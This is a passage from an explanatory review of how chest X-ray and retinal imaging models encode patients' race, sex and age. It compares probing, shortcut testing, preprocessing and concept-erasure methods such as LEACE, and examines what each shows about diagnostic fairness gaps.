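These are AUROCs for each group against the other two. The network trained on photographs can't have learned anything about race in X-rays, yet the probe predicts race as well from its features as from the disease model's. Features that describe edges and textures in general will also describe those that differ between groups. Race can also be predicted from the features of the disease model trained only on White patients, although race could not have helped that model to diagnose anyone because it was the same for everyone in the training data. Probes for sex gave a similar result, with AUROCs above 0.90 for the photograph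 network and for a disease model trained only on men.

The disease models also started from weights learned on photographs, so some of the information the probe detects may have been present before they were trained on X-rays. These findings show that a probe would give much the same result whether or not the disease model used race, but they don't prove that the model ignores race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for retinal photographs and skin images also encode patient attributes, so if encoding proved use, nearly all medical imaging models would count as using them. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same distinction for tissue slides, where being able to predict demographics shows only that a model could use them.

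### What remained of the racial gap

Glocker and colleagues then compared diagnostic error rates across racial groups. For each finding, they set one threshold at which 20% of all the images without the finding were false positives. They repeated the comparison on their resampled test sets, in which the groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates.

| Measure | Original test set (White / Asian / Black) | Resampled test set (White / Asian / Black) |
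|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy, CheXpert | 20% / 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% / 20% |
| Sick patients called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 17% / 25% | 20% / 19% / 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% / 78% / 71% | 78% / 80% / 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% / 84% / 79% | 85% / 82% / 80% |

Age is a likely reason the underdiagnosis gap almost disappeared. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the other groups, and in the disease model's embedding, younger patients clustered with the "No Finding" cases. A model that treats signs of youth as signs of health will miss more disease in any younger group. But the resampled test set doesn't represent a real patient population. Among the patients the Boston hospital actually treated, the model still classified 25% of sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of sick White patients.

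For pleural effusion, the gap between Black and White patients stayed at 6 percentage points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC-CXR after resampling. Black patients also had fewer false positives, so the model seems to give them lower effusion scores in general. One possible explanation is that the model uses signs of race to estimate how likely an effusion is, since the label was rarer among Black patients in both training sets. Alternatively, Black patients' effusions may have been smaller, or their labels may have contained more errors. Resampling can't separate these explanations because it changes only the test set, not the model.

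The researchers also tested the CheXpert model on Boston images and vice versa, and found similar gaps. They took this as a sign that the gaps came from the test data and not the model. That is reasonable for "No Finding" but less convincing for effusion, because two models trained on data with the same association could both have learned it.

### Training on disease, sex and race together

If race helps to diagnose a disease, a network also trained to predict race might diagnose the disease better. Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race from one shared embedding, with a separate prediction layer for each. Its AUROCs for disease were within about 0.01 of the ordinary model's, which they interpret as a sign that race and sex are not informative for these diagnoses.

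They raise the objection that the ordinary model might already encode each patient's race, so adding race would change nothing. They reply that a probe should then predict race from the ordinary model about as well as the joint model does, but the probe's AUROC was about 0.17 lower. This doesn't rule out the objection, because a model could use a faint signal of race without encoding all of it. A difference in disease rates of this size would also add little to the AUROC of a model that can already detect the fluid.

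The error rates changed more than the AUROCs. In MIMIC-CXR, the joint model detected 86% of effusions in White patients and 74% in Black patients, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 5. False alarms among Black patients fell from 15% to 11%. In CheXpert, the detection gap was 8 points instead of 6. One would expect these changes if the model had begun to use race as a clue to how common effusions are. Glocker and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and chance differences in training could explain part of it, because there was only one network of each kind.

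Last, the researchers inspected the embedding directly using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which patients' embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. They took 1,000 patients from each racial group in the resampled CheXpert test set and examined the first four directions. In the ordinary model, the first direction separated sick patients from healthy ones and showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. In the joint model, the first direction separated the sexes, the second separated sick patients from healthy ones, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth.

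Glocker and colleagues suggest that disease and race are therefore largely unrelated in the embedding, as in the example with p + q and p − q. But the method forces the directions to be at right angles, and a prediction layer can combine several of them. The first three directions accounted for only about 53% of the variation in the ordinary model. Statistical tests on the final scores were less reassuring than the plots. Even after resampling, the effusion scores of Black patients differed significantly from those of both other groups, while men's and women's scores did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers concluded that there was no strong evidence that the models used race, but they could not exclude a weak effect.

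### Foundation models with stronger encoding and larger gaps

A *foundation model* is a network trained on a very large dataset so that others can build many different models on top of it. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied the same inspection to a foundation model trained first on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. The model's owners released only an interface that turns an X-ray into an embedding, so nobody else could retrain the network. The researchers trained three disease classifiers of increasing complexity on these embeddings and compared them with their earlier DenseNet-121.

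The 12 comparisons between groups covered four pairs (men and women, and each pair of racial groups) along each of the first three directions. Ten were significant in the foundation model and four in the DenseNet-121. Performance was sensitivity minus the false positive rate, on resampled test sets. For "No Finding", the foundation model's classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than their average over all groups. For effusion, they scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The DenseNet-121 had smaller differences between groups and did better overall.

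A comparison of two networks can't support the abstract's claim that bias in the foundation model "led to" the unequal performance. The researchers trained all of the DenseNet-121's layers on CheXpert but kept the foundation model frozen, which they acknowledge may explain part of the difference. The two networks also learned from different patients in different countries. Any of these differences could have produced larger gaps even if the classifiers did not use sex or race.

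*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, compared the demographic information encoded by CheXzero with radiologists' judgements. CheXzero learned from MIMIC-CXR images and their written reports, without disease labels. Three radiologists with over ten years of experience in chest imaging judged sex, age and race from the X-ray alone, using 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by all three attributes. Probes on CheXzero's embedding had an AUROC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

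The comparison was uneven because the probes, unlike the radiologists, had been trained for the task on labelled examples. A little instruction might have helped the radiologists, as it helped the ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero's diagnoses with those of three other radiologists, who had already read the same 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings, but the share of disease it missed differed more between groups than the share they missed. The size of the racial gap is uncertain because Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert images, and a test set with the same mix would contain only about 36 images from them. On a much larger Spanish collection, which has no data on race, the share of cases CheXzero missed differed between men and women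 by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. It differed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

The study suggests that encoding might cause these gaps but does not test this. CheXzero encodes attributes that radiologists can't see and has larger gaps than they do, but it also differs from them in nearly every other way.

### When biased labels make a network encode more

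A better test is to change one thing in a single kind of model and see what else changes. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) did this by corrupting the labels. In each of 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, the researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, as if doctors had missed their disease. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them against the original labels.

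The theory behind the experiment is that a network can reproduce such a bias only if it can recognise the group. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain faint shadow have an effusion, and the labels omit a quarter of the effusions in women. A network that can tell the sexes apart will learn a 45% probability of effusion for women with the shadow and 60% for men. With a threshold of 50%, it will miss these effusions in women. A network that can't tell the sexes apart will learn the average, 52.5% if both are equally common, and detect them in both sexes.

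The results fitted this account. When a network trained to predict the group had an AUROC below 0.9, as with sex in retinal photographs, the corrupted labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further when the group was easier to recognise. However, every combination above 0.9 came from chest X-rays, so some other property of those images may have contributed.

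The researchers then probed all the models. Those trained on corrupted labels encoded the attribute more strongly the easier it was to recognise in the image, while those trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. Networks therefore seem to encode more about a group when that information helps them predict the labels. A rise in encoding relative to a comparison model can be a warning, but not a dependable one. In the OSCAR experiments on CheXpert, a ResNet50 that relied heavily on sex and one trained on balanced data gave nearly identical probe results.

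### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change the encoding itself. Their method trains many versions of one diagnostic model that encode an attribute more or less strongly, then checks whether the less fair versions are the ones that encode it more. For age, it has four steps:

1. Give the network two prediction layers or branches on one shared embedding, one for the disease and one for age.
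2. In each training step, change the weights w of the shared network in proportion to −(∂L_disease/∂w + λ ∂L_age/∂w), where L is the loss for each task. A positive λ makes age easier to predict from the embedding. A negative λ makes it harder, which is called gradient reversal. With λ at zero, the network trains on the disease alone.
3. Train five networks from different random starting points at each of 25 values of λ, which gives 125 models.
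4. Freeze each model, measure its encoding with a new probe, measure its fairness, and calculate the rank correlation between the two.

The probe's average error in years measures how much a model encodes about age. In the NIH chest X-rays, a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years. The probe's error on an ordinary effusion model was about 11.8 years, so that model encoded a little about age.

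For fairness, the researchers fit two logistic regressions that predict a positive result from the patient's age, one among patients with the disease and one among patients without it. The *separation* score is the average size of the two slopes:

s = (|β_sick| + |β_healthy|) / 2

A score of zero means that neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate rises or falls steadily with age. Brown and colleagues convert a score of 0.01 into a 10.5% change in performance per decade, since e^(0.01 × 10) is 1.105. Strictly, this is a change in the odds of a positive result. If sensitivity is 80% at one age, the odds are 4 to 1, and raising them by 10.5% gives a sensitivity of about 81.5%.

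The researchers checked the method by removing some patients from the training data so that age became a stronger or weaker clue to effusion. They also tested a model for enlarged hearts in CheXpert, with race as the attribute, and a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair.

| Diagnosis and attribute | Link in the training data | Correlation |
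|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Patients with effusion 3 years older on average | 0.22 |
| Effusion, age | 11 years older (skewed on purpose) | 0.67 |
| Effusion, age | Same average age (balanced on purpose) | −0.12, not significant |
| Enlarged heart, race | 19.8% of Black and 11.5% of White patients | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Patients with acne 19 years younger | 0.18, not significant |

The ordinary effusion models had a separation of 0.040 with the skewed data, 0.011 with the original data and 0.002 with the balanced data. Gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness caused by the skew but slightly reduced accuracy. Balancing the data removed most of the original unfairness without reducing accuracy. Some of the models for enlarged hearts were fairer than the ordinary one and equally accurate.

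The most direct evidence that encoding doesn't imply use comes from models that encoded age equally well. Among those with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on skewed data. An auditor who saw only the probe's result could not have distinguished almost perfectly fair models from models whose odds of a positive result changed by 47% per decade. In more recent work on foundation models, Kim and colleagues found that sex was easy to read from embeddings even though the diagnoses based on them hardly depended on it. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that encoding is also of little use for predicting whether a model reveals who was in its training data.

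### Why varying the encoding is stronger evidence

Measuring the level of encoding and the gap in a single model doesn't show what the gap would have been with less encoding. Comparing two existing models, such as the DenseNet-121 and the foundation model, doesn't help much because they differ in many other ways. In shortcut testing, all 125 models have the same architecture, images and labels, and differ only in λ and the random starting point. If fairness changes steadily with λ, the change in training must have caused it.

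But the researchers control λ, which affects more than encoding. An embedding that contains less about age may also contain less about the disease, because signs such as an enlarged heart are informative about both. A model can then become "fairer" by getting worse at diagnosis, since even a model that calls everyone sick has a separation of zero. Brown and colleagues excluded effusion models with an AUROC below 0.8, which removes the worst cases but still allows a considerable drop from the ordinary model's 0.882.

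The conclusion also depends on statistical significance, so the acne result is weaker than it looks. The skin model was clearly less sensitive to acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause, and suggest that acne may look different at different ages or that some groups had too few examples. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Training more models could make a correlation of either size significant, because the method tests whether an effect exists, not how large it is.

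In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) report two other findings from the same chest X-rays that complicate this result. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), fairness in the original data did not depend on how strongly models encoded age. For a label covering any abnormality, models that encoded age more strongly were fairer. They suggest that the ordinary model used age too little for this task. If so, removing age from the embedding would have made its errors more unequal.

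The supplement also tests the method on a case where the answer is known. The researchers added a red or green square to images of handwritten digits and varied how well its colour predicted whether the digit was below 5. The method detected the shortcut in all 50 trials with a strong link and falsely reported one in 3 of 50 trials with a weak link. A coloured square is a much simpler feature than age in an X-ray, and the medical models have no known answer to check the method against.

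The method requires the training data, the patients' attributes and enough computing power for 125 training runs. A hospital that buys a finished model usually has none of these. Even for the developer, a positive result describes a way of training on a particular dataset and doesn't identify which of a given patient's diagnoses would change.

These findings also depend on the probe. Brown and colleagues found that adding one or two hidden layers to their probe made no material difference, but this isn't true in general. CheXzero appeared to encode less when Yang and colleagues used written prompts about a patient's sex, age or race instead of a trained probe. After Kim and colleagues removed everything about sex and race that a linear model could use, a small neural network could still predict sex from the same embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. A model that seems to have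 lost an attribute may therefore still encode it in a form that a weak probe can't detect, and a diagnostic model with more than one layer after the embedding could use it.

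## Removing the attribute from images and embeddings

If a model encodes a patient's age, sex or race, developers can try to remove that information by altering the image before the network processes it, or the embedding before the prediction layer uses it. Either method may make the attribute harder to predict but also make the diagnoses worse, or leave the gap between groups unchanged.

### Retinal photographs reduced to blood vessels

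Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease that can blind premature babies. Black babies tend to have more darkly pigmented retinas than White babies, so a network can easily predict race from a colour photograph of the retina. Some developers of diagnostic models therefore convert each photograph into a map of the blood vessels, assuming that this removes differences in pigmentation.

Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, tested the assumption on 4,095 photographs of 245 babies whose parents had reported their race as Black or White. Every baby had normal retinal vessels, so visible disease could not give race away. A neural network called a U-Net assigned each pixel a value from 0 to 255 according to how likely it was to belong to a main vessel. The researchers then removed more and more detail from these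 maps and trained a new network to predict race from each version. An earlier account of the study, *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021), gives the scores:

| Version of the image | AUROC for race, single image | AUROC for race, all of a baby's images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Vessel map in shades of grey | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Every pixel above 0 turned white | 0.974 | 0.999 |
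| Vessels also thinned to one pixel | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| Grey map, only values of 200 or more | 0.790 | 0.936 |
| Grey map, only values of 250 or more | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| Grey map, only values of 10 or less | 0.905 | 0.965 |

The networks could predict race without colour, and even when every vessel had the same brightness and width. Much of the information was in the faintest pixels. A map with only pixel values up to 10 looks black to a person, but a network could still predict race from it. Discarding the faint pixels lowered the score, but for single images the score came close to chance only when almost none of the vessels remained.

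The researchers' leading theory is that the U-Net handles dark and light retinas differently. White babies made up 93% of its training data, and it marked more vessels in their photographs. The vessels themselves could also differ between the groups, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the theory is right, a step meant to remove pigmentation turned it into a different proxy for race. The final test used only 70 babies, and it measured whether race was predictable, not whether a model that diagnoses the disease relies on it.

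### Distorting the X-ray

Converting a photograph into a vessel map requires choosing which features to keep. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried to make demographic features harder to learn without first locating them. They used *augmentation*, which randomly alters each image so that a network can't depend on its exact details, and which doesn't require knowing any patient's age, sex or race. They rotated MIMIC-CXR images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect.

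| Predicted attribute | AUROC, original images | AUROC, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| Asian | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Under 40 | 0.965 | 0.843 |
| 80 or older | 0.899 | 0.818 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

Sex was almost as easy to predict as before, perhaps because a breast shadow is still recognisable after rotation. The lower scores for race and age suggest that the networks had partly depended on proportions or fine detail. But distorted images are harder to learn from in general, and the networks trained for at most 15 passes through the data, so longer training might have raised the scores.

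The researchers then trained a diagnostic model on distorted images and tested it on ordinary ones. The average AUROC over ten findings was 0.744 without augmentation and 0.724 with it. Its effect on the gaps between groups depended on the measure:

| Groups compared | Gap in AUROC, before → after | Gap in error rates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.040 → 0.035 | 0.055 → 0.052 |
| Age | 0.114 → 0.125 | 0.208 → 0.179 |
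| Sex | 0.010 → 0.014 | 0.027 → 0.021 |

For age and sex, the error rates became more equal while the AUROCs became less equal. The 95% intervals overlap so much that none of these changes is conclusive on its own. Still, whether the model appears to have become fairer depends on which of the two measures a paper reports.

Wang and colleagues found larger effects in brain scans. Augmentation reduced the AUROC for predicting sex from 0.856 to 0.555, and the gap in error rates between men and women in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.258 to 0.178. The test set had only 243 scans. Neither age nor sex was significantly associated with Alzheimer's disease in this dataset, so a model would have gained little from using either as a shortcut. The augmentation may have narrowed the gap by making the model more robust in general rather than by hiding the patient's sex.

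### Keeping only the lungs

A developer who thinks a diagnosis should depend on the lungs could remove the rest of the X-ray. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. *Masking* removes everything except the lungs and a margin around them. *Cropping* cuts the image down to a rectangle that contains the lungs, so the heart and some surrounding tissue remain. They also tested a third method, which adjusts the contrast separately in small tiles and removes nothing.

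They trained DenseNet-121 models on 34,400 images from Boston and tested them on 1,430 other Boston images and 51,627 images from Stanford, repeating each experiment five times. They measured racial encoding with a probe. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Boston and the second for Stanford.

| Images | AUROC for race | AUROC for diagnosis | Average racial gap in diagnostic AUROC |
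|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.639 / 0.623 | 0.764 / 0.742 | 0.033 / 0.078 |
| Masked | 0.630 / 0.566 | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.032 / 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.641 / 0.593 | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.035 / 0.068 |
| Contrast adjusted | 0.642 / 0.624 | 0.765 / 0.738 | 0.028 / 0.071 |

At Stanford, masking reduced racial encoding the most, but it made diagnosis clearly worse and did not narrow the racial gap. Masking can remove useful context around the lungs, and its sharp edges may give the network a new feature to use. Cropping had almost no effect on accuracy and reduced the gap by 0.010. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can effectively reduce racial shortcut learning.

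The table only weakly supports that conclusion. Contrast adjustment narrowed the Stanford gap nearly as much as cropping did, although it left racial encoding unchanged. In Boston, cropping improved neither measure. The paper also gives no margin of error for the gaps, so a difference of 0.010 could be due to chance.

Cropping may not have removed any information about race. The researchers used the Stanford images only for testing, so they must have trained the race probe in Boston, where its score was as high with cropped images as with whole ones. The score may have been lower at Stanford because the features the probe had learned in Boston worked less well at another hospital. Training a probe on Stanford patients could settle this.

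Sutariya and Petersen's baseline model also had less information about race to remove than usual. It used ordinary augmentation and, in line with Lotter's work on acquisition, only frontal views. Its AUROC for race was 0.64, compared with about 0.78 for the CheXpert disease model that Glocker and colleagues probed. Sutariya and Petersen point out that preprocessing might affect a model without these precautions differently.

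### Subtracting the attribute from an embedding

An embedding is easier to edit than an image because it is just a list of numbers. *Residualisation* is one of the simplest methods:

1. For each number x in the embedding, fit a regression that predicts it from the attribute a: x̂(a) = b₀ + b₁a.
2. Subtract the prediction: x̃ = x − x̂(a).
3. Train a new diagnostic classifier on what remains.

For sex, this amounts to subtracting each group's average. If a number averages 1.2 for women and 1.0 for men, the method subtracts 1.2 for every woman and 1.0 for every man, so both averages become zero. It requires the recorded attribute for every patient, including new ones.

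*Concept erasure* changes an embedding so that a given class of classifier can't recover the attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced a version called least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. It needs the attribute only for the patients used to set it up, because afterwards it estimates the attribute from the embedding itself. For an attribute with two groups, the formula reduces to

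r(x) = x − t(x) d, where t(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Here x is a patient's embedding, μ is the average embedding, and d is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the embedding's numbers vary together, and t(x) measures how far the embedding lies towards one group. The average of t(x) differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting t(x) times d from each embedding makes the groups' average embeddings equal.

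For attributes with more than two groups, LEACE rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that separate the groups' averages, and then reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance.

Belrose and colleagues prove that equal averages are exactly what it takes to defeat a linear classifier. Such a classifier calculates a score w·x + b, and the average score in a group depends only on the group's average embedding:

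E[w·x + b | group] = w·E[x | group] + b

If the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives every patient the same probability. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training loss. It is guaranteed only for the data used to set up the method, because the averages may differ slightly in new data.

### What equal averages leave behind

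Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the embedding is 5 for every woman, 4 for half of the men and 6 for the other half. Both groups average 5, and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 because half of the men score below the women and half above. A small neural network can learn that 5 means a woman and classify everyone correctly.

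Residualisation can also create such a clue. Suppose one number in the embedding is exactly zero for many patients of both sexes. Subtracting 1.2 from women's values and 1.0 from men's turns those zeros into −1.2 for women and −1.0 for men, and a neural network could learn to recognise those two values. This may partly explain why a small neural network could still predict race from embeddings that Kim and colleagues had residualised, and did so better than linear probes had from the original embeddings. A neural network is also a stronger probe than a linear one, which may account for some of the difference.

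Nonlinear erasure methods try to remove these traces as well. One approach trains a neural network to predict the attribute and adjusts the embedding until the network fails. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), such training can be unstable and often leaves some of the attribute behind. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions in the embedding, and keeping fewer makes the attribute harder to recover. Stronger removal tends to make an embedding less useful for other tasks. The method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) erases an attribute gradually so that developers can track this loss of usefulness.

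Linear erasure causes another problem when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a score averages m₁ among sick patients and m₀ among healthy ones, and these averages are the same in both groups. If the prevalences are π₁ and π₂, the groups' overall averages differ by

(π₁ − π₂)(m₁ − m₀)

In the worked example on withholding an attribute, prevalence is 40% in one group and 10% in the other. If sick patients score 1 on average and healthy patients score 0, the groups average 0.4 and 0.1. Residualisation subtracts each group's average from its members' scores, leaving sick patients with an average of 0.6 in the first group and 0.9 in the second. The groups' overall averages are now equal, but patients with the same diagnosis now score differently depending on their group, so the score helps identify which group they belong to.

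*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, a linear eraser can't make the groups' averages equal both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it also removes all linear information about the diagnosis. The paper's example uses chest X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, an attempt to detect the tube across all patients did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, so the erasure seemed to have worked, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

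Their alternative makes the averages equal only within each diagnosis. With it, a linear classifier regained most of the diagnostic accuracy it had lost with ordinary LEACE. The study was about privacy, and its X-ray experiments didn't include age, sex or race, so the method's effect on fairness is unknown.

### Removing sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings

Kim and colleagues used residualisation to find out which patient characteristics a diagnosis depends on. They used six foundation models to embed 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images and trained linear classifiers for ten findings on the frozen embeddings. They then removed one of 24 characteristics at a time from the embeddings, retrained the classifiers and recorded how much the AUROC fell. The characteristics were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 illnesses from hospital records.

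The typical odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a characteristic is associated with the findings. A ratio of 1.5 means the odds of a finding are typically 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other.

| Characteristic | AUROC of a linear probe | Typical odds ratio | Diagnostic AUROC lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.5 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 1.4 | 0.015 |
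| Age | Not comparable (continuous) | 1.3 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 1.3 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.1 | Less than 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the embeddings but made almost no difference to the diagnoses. Across all characteristics, findings and models, how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding explained 51% of the variation in AUROC loss. Among the yes-or-no characteristics, adding how strongly the embeddings encoded the characteristic explained less than one percentage point more. This makes sense because information about a patient's sex does little to improve a classifier's predictions if men and women have the finding about equally often.

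The original classifiers may have relied on sex even though removing it caused only a small loss. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each removal, and a retrained classifier can make up for a missing feature with others that contain similar information. The experiment shows how well a linear classifier can do without an attribute's linear signal. Testing how much the original classifier relied on that signal would require keeping its weights fixed.

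The researchers repeated the removal with a nonlinear method for five characteristics. Heart failure and age still had the largest effects, and sex and race had the smallest, at about a fifth of the effect of heart failure. So the order doesn't seem to depend on using a linear method.

Removing race hardly changed the gap in AUROC between racial groups. For each finding, the researchers measured this gap by subtracting the lowest AUROC among four racial groups from the highest. The average gap was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. In another test, removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered overall AUROC by 0.026 but changed the average gap between sexes and between age groups by only 0.0003. The gap for pleural effusion narrowed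 from 0.018 to 0.006, while the gap for atelectasis widened from 0.031 to 0.038.

Some of the racial gap is probably noise from small samples, which removing race can't correct. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of four groups' scores, so it would be above zero even if the groups differed only by chance, and the study included groups with as few as 30 images. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUROCs were all between 0.752 and 0.767.

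### Erasing age and missed disease in younger patients

Askari and Golnari got a more encouraging result with LEACE. They used 44,622 CheXpert images from 15,000 patients and erased age group, sex and race together from the embeddings of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then trained small neural networks to make the diagnoses and compared underdiagnosis rates in 3,000 test patients, applying the same threshold to everyone.

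Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP classifier misclassified sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients aged 60 to 80. After erasure, the gap was 5.4 points. The table also shows how well a neural probe could predict each attribute.

| | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
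| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and White patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |
| Neural probe's AUROC for age | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| Neural probe's AUROC for race | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| Neural probe's AUROC for sex | 0.914 → 0.794 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The underdiagnosis gap for younger patients narrowed more in the model that lost more age information, as one would expect if age was responsible, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Sex remained almost perfectly predictable in RAD-DINO, with no visible effect on underdiagnosis, since the gap between men and women was close to zero before and after.

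Erasure did not benefit every group. Before erasure, the model with BiomedCLIP missed disease 2.7 percentage points less often in patients over 80 than in those aged 60 to 80. After erasure, it missed disease 3.5 points more often in the older group.

The evidence is also limited. The confidence intervals come from only three runs, and the one for the change in the Black–White gap on BiomedCLIP includes zero. The researchers fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including the test patients, because they wanted to study the effect of erasure, not build a usable model. Erasure might work less well on patients who weren't used to fit it.

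### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kim and colleagues | Askari and Golnari |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
| Diagnosis | Ten specific findings | "No Finding" |
| What they removed | Race, heart conditions and age, in several combinations | Age, sex and race together |
| Classifier | Linear | Small neural network |
| Measure of fairness | Gap in AUROC | Gap in underdiagnosis at a shared threshold |
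| Main result | Almost no change | Smaller age gaps |

The measure is probably the most important difference. Kim and colleagues residualised race by subtracting the same vector from the embedding of every patient in a racial group. In a linear classifier, this shifts all of the group's scores equally and leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC within the group stays the same unless retraining changes the classifier's weights. A change from 0.071 to 0.070 is close to what this arithmetic would produce whether or not the original classifier relied on race.

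Shifting all of a group's scores can still change who gets a diagnosis. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the model ranked patients perfectly within both groups but missed a sick patient in group B, whose scores were all 0.15 lower. If erasure raised every score in group B by 0.15, the model would detect that patient, and the AUROC would still be 1.

A similar effect could explain the result for patients under 40. If the classifier treated signs of youth as signs of health, erasing age should raise young patients' disease scores and lower those of the oldest patients, which fits the increase in missed disease among those over 80. This is only an approximation, because LEACE and a neural network don't move everyone's score by exactly the same amount. The two measures also diverged in the augmentation experiment, where the age gap in AUROC widened while the gap in error rates narrowed.

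Kim and colleagues also measured errors at a threshold and found gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates between age groups and between racial groups. But they based their conclusion about removal on AUROC, so their results don't show whether removing age or race would have narrowed those larger gaps.

The choice of attribute explains some of the remaining disagreement. The reliable improvements in Askari and Golnari were all for age, which was far more useful to the classifiers in the other study than sex or race. For race, the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The racial gap on RAD-DINO barely changed, and the larger change on BiomedCLIP could be chance. Even if that change is real, erasing race may not have caused it. Black patients in CheXpert are several years younger on average than White patients, so erasing age alone could have narrowed the racial gap.

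The attribute can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues also removed age, together with the two heart conditions, and saw no overall change in the gaps between age groups. The choice of diagnoses may matter, since they left out "No Finding", the label for which signs of youth are probably most useful. Kim and colleagues also ignored findings that a report didn't mention, whereas Askari and Golnari counted them as absent. With unmentioned findings ignored, over 90% of the remaining labels were positive for three of the ten findings, including atelectasis, which makes the AUROCs for those three less stable.

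The hospital is a less likely explanation, at least for race. In a limited check on CheXpert Plus, Kim and colleagues again found that removing race hardly affected the diagnoses and that a racial gap remained. They did not report a similar check for age. Age gaps vary between collections. In the NIH images, Askari and Golnari found that patients aged 60 to 80 were underdiagnosed less often than those aged 40 to 60. They erased attributes only in CheXpert, so the benefit for younger patients may not extend to other hospitals.

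The type of classifier doesn't seem to explain the difference between the studies. A neural network can use the nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves, so erasure should affect it less than it affects a linear classifier, yet the study with neural networks found the larger effect. The choice of foundation model can't explain much either, because both studies included BiomedCLIP.

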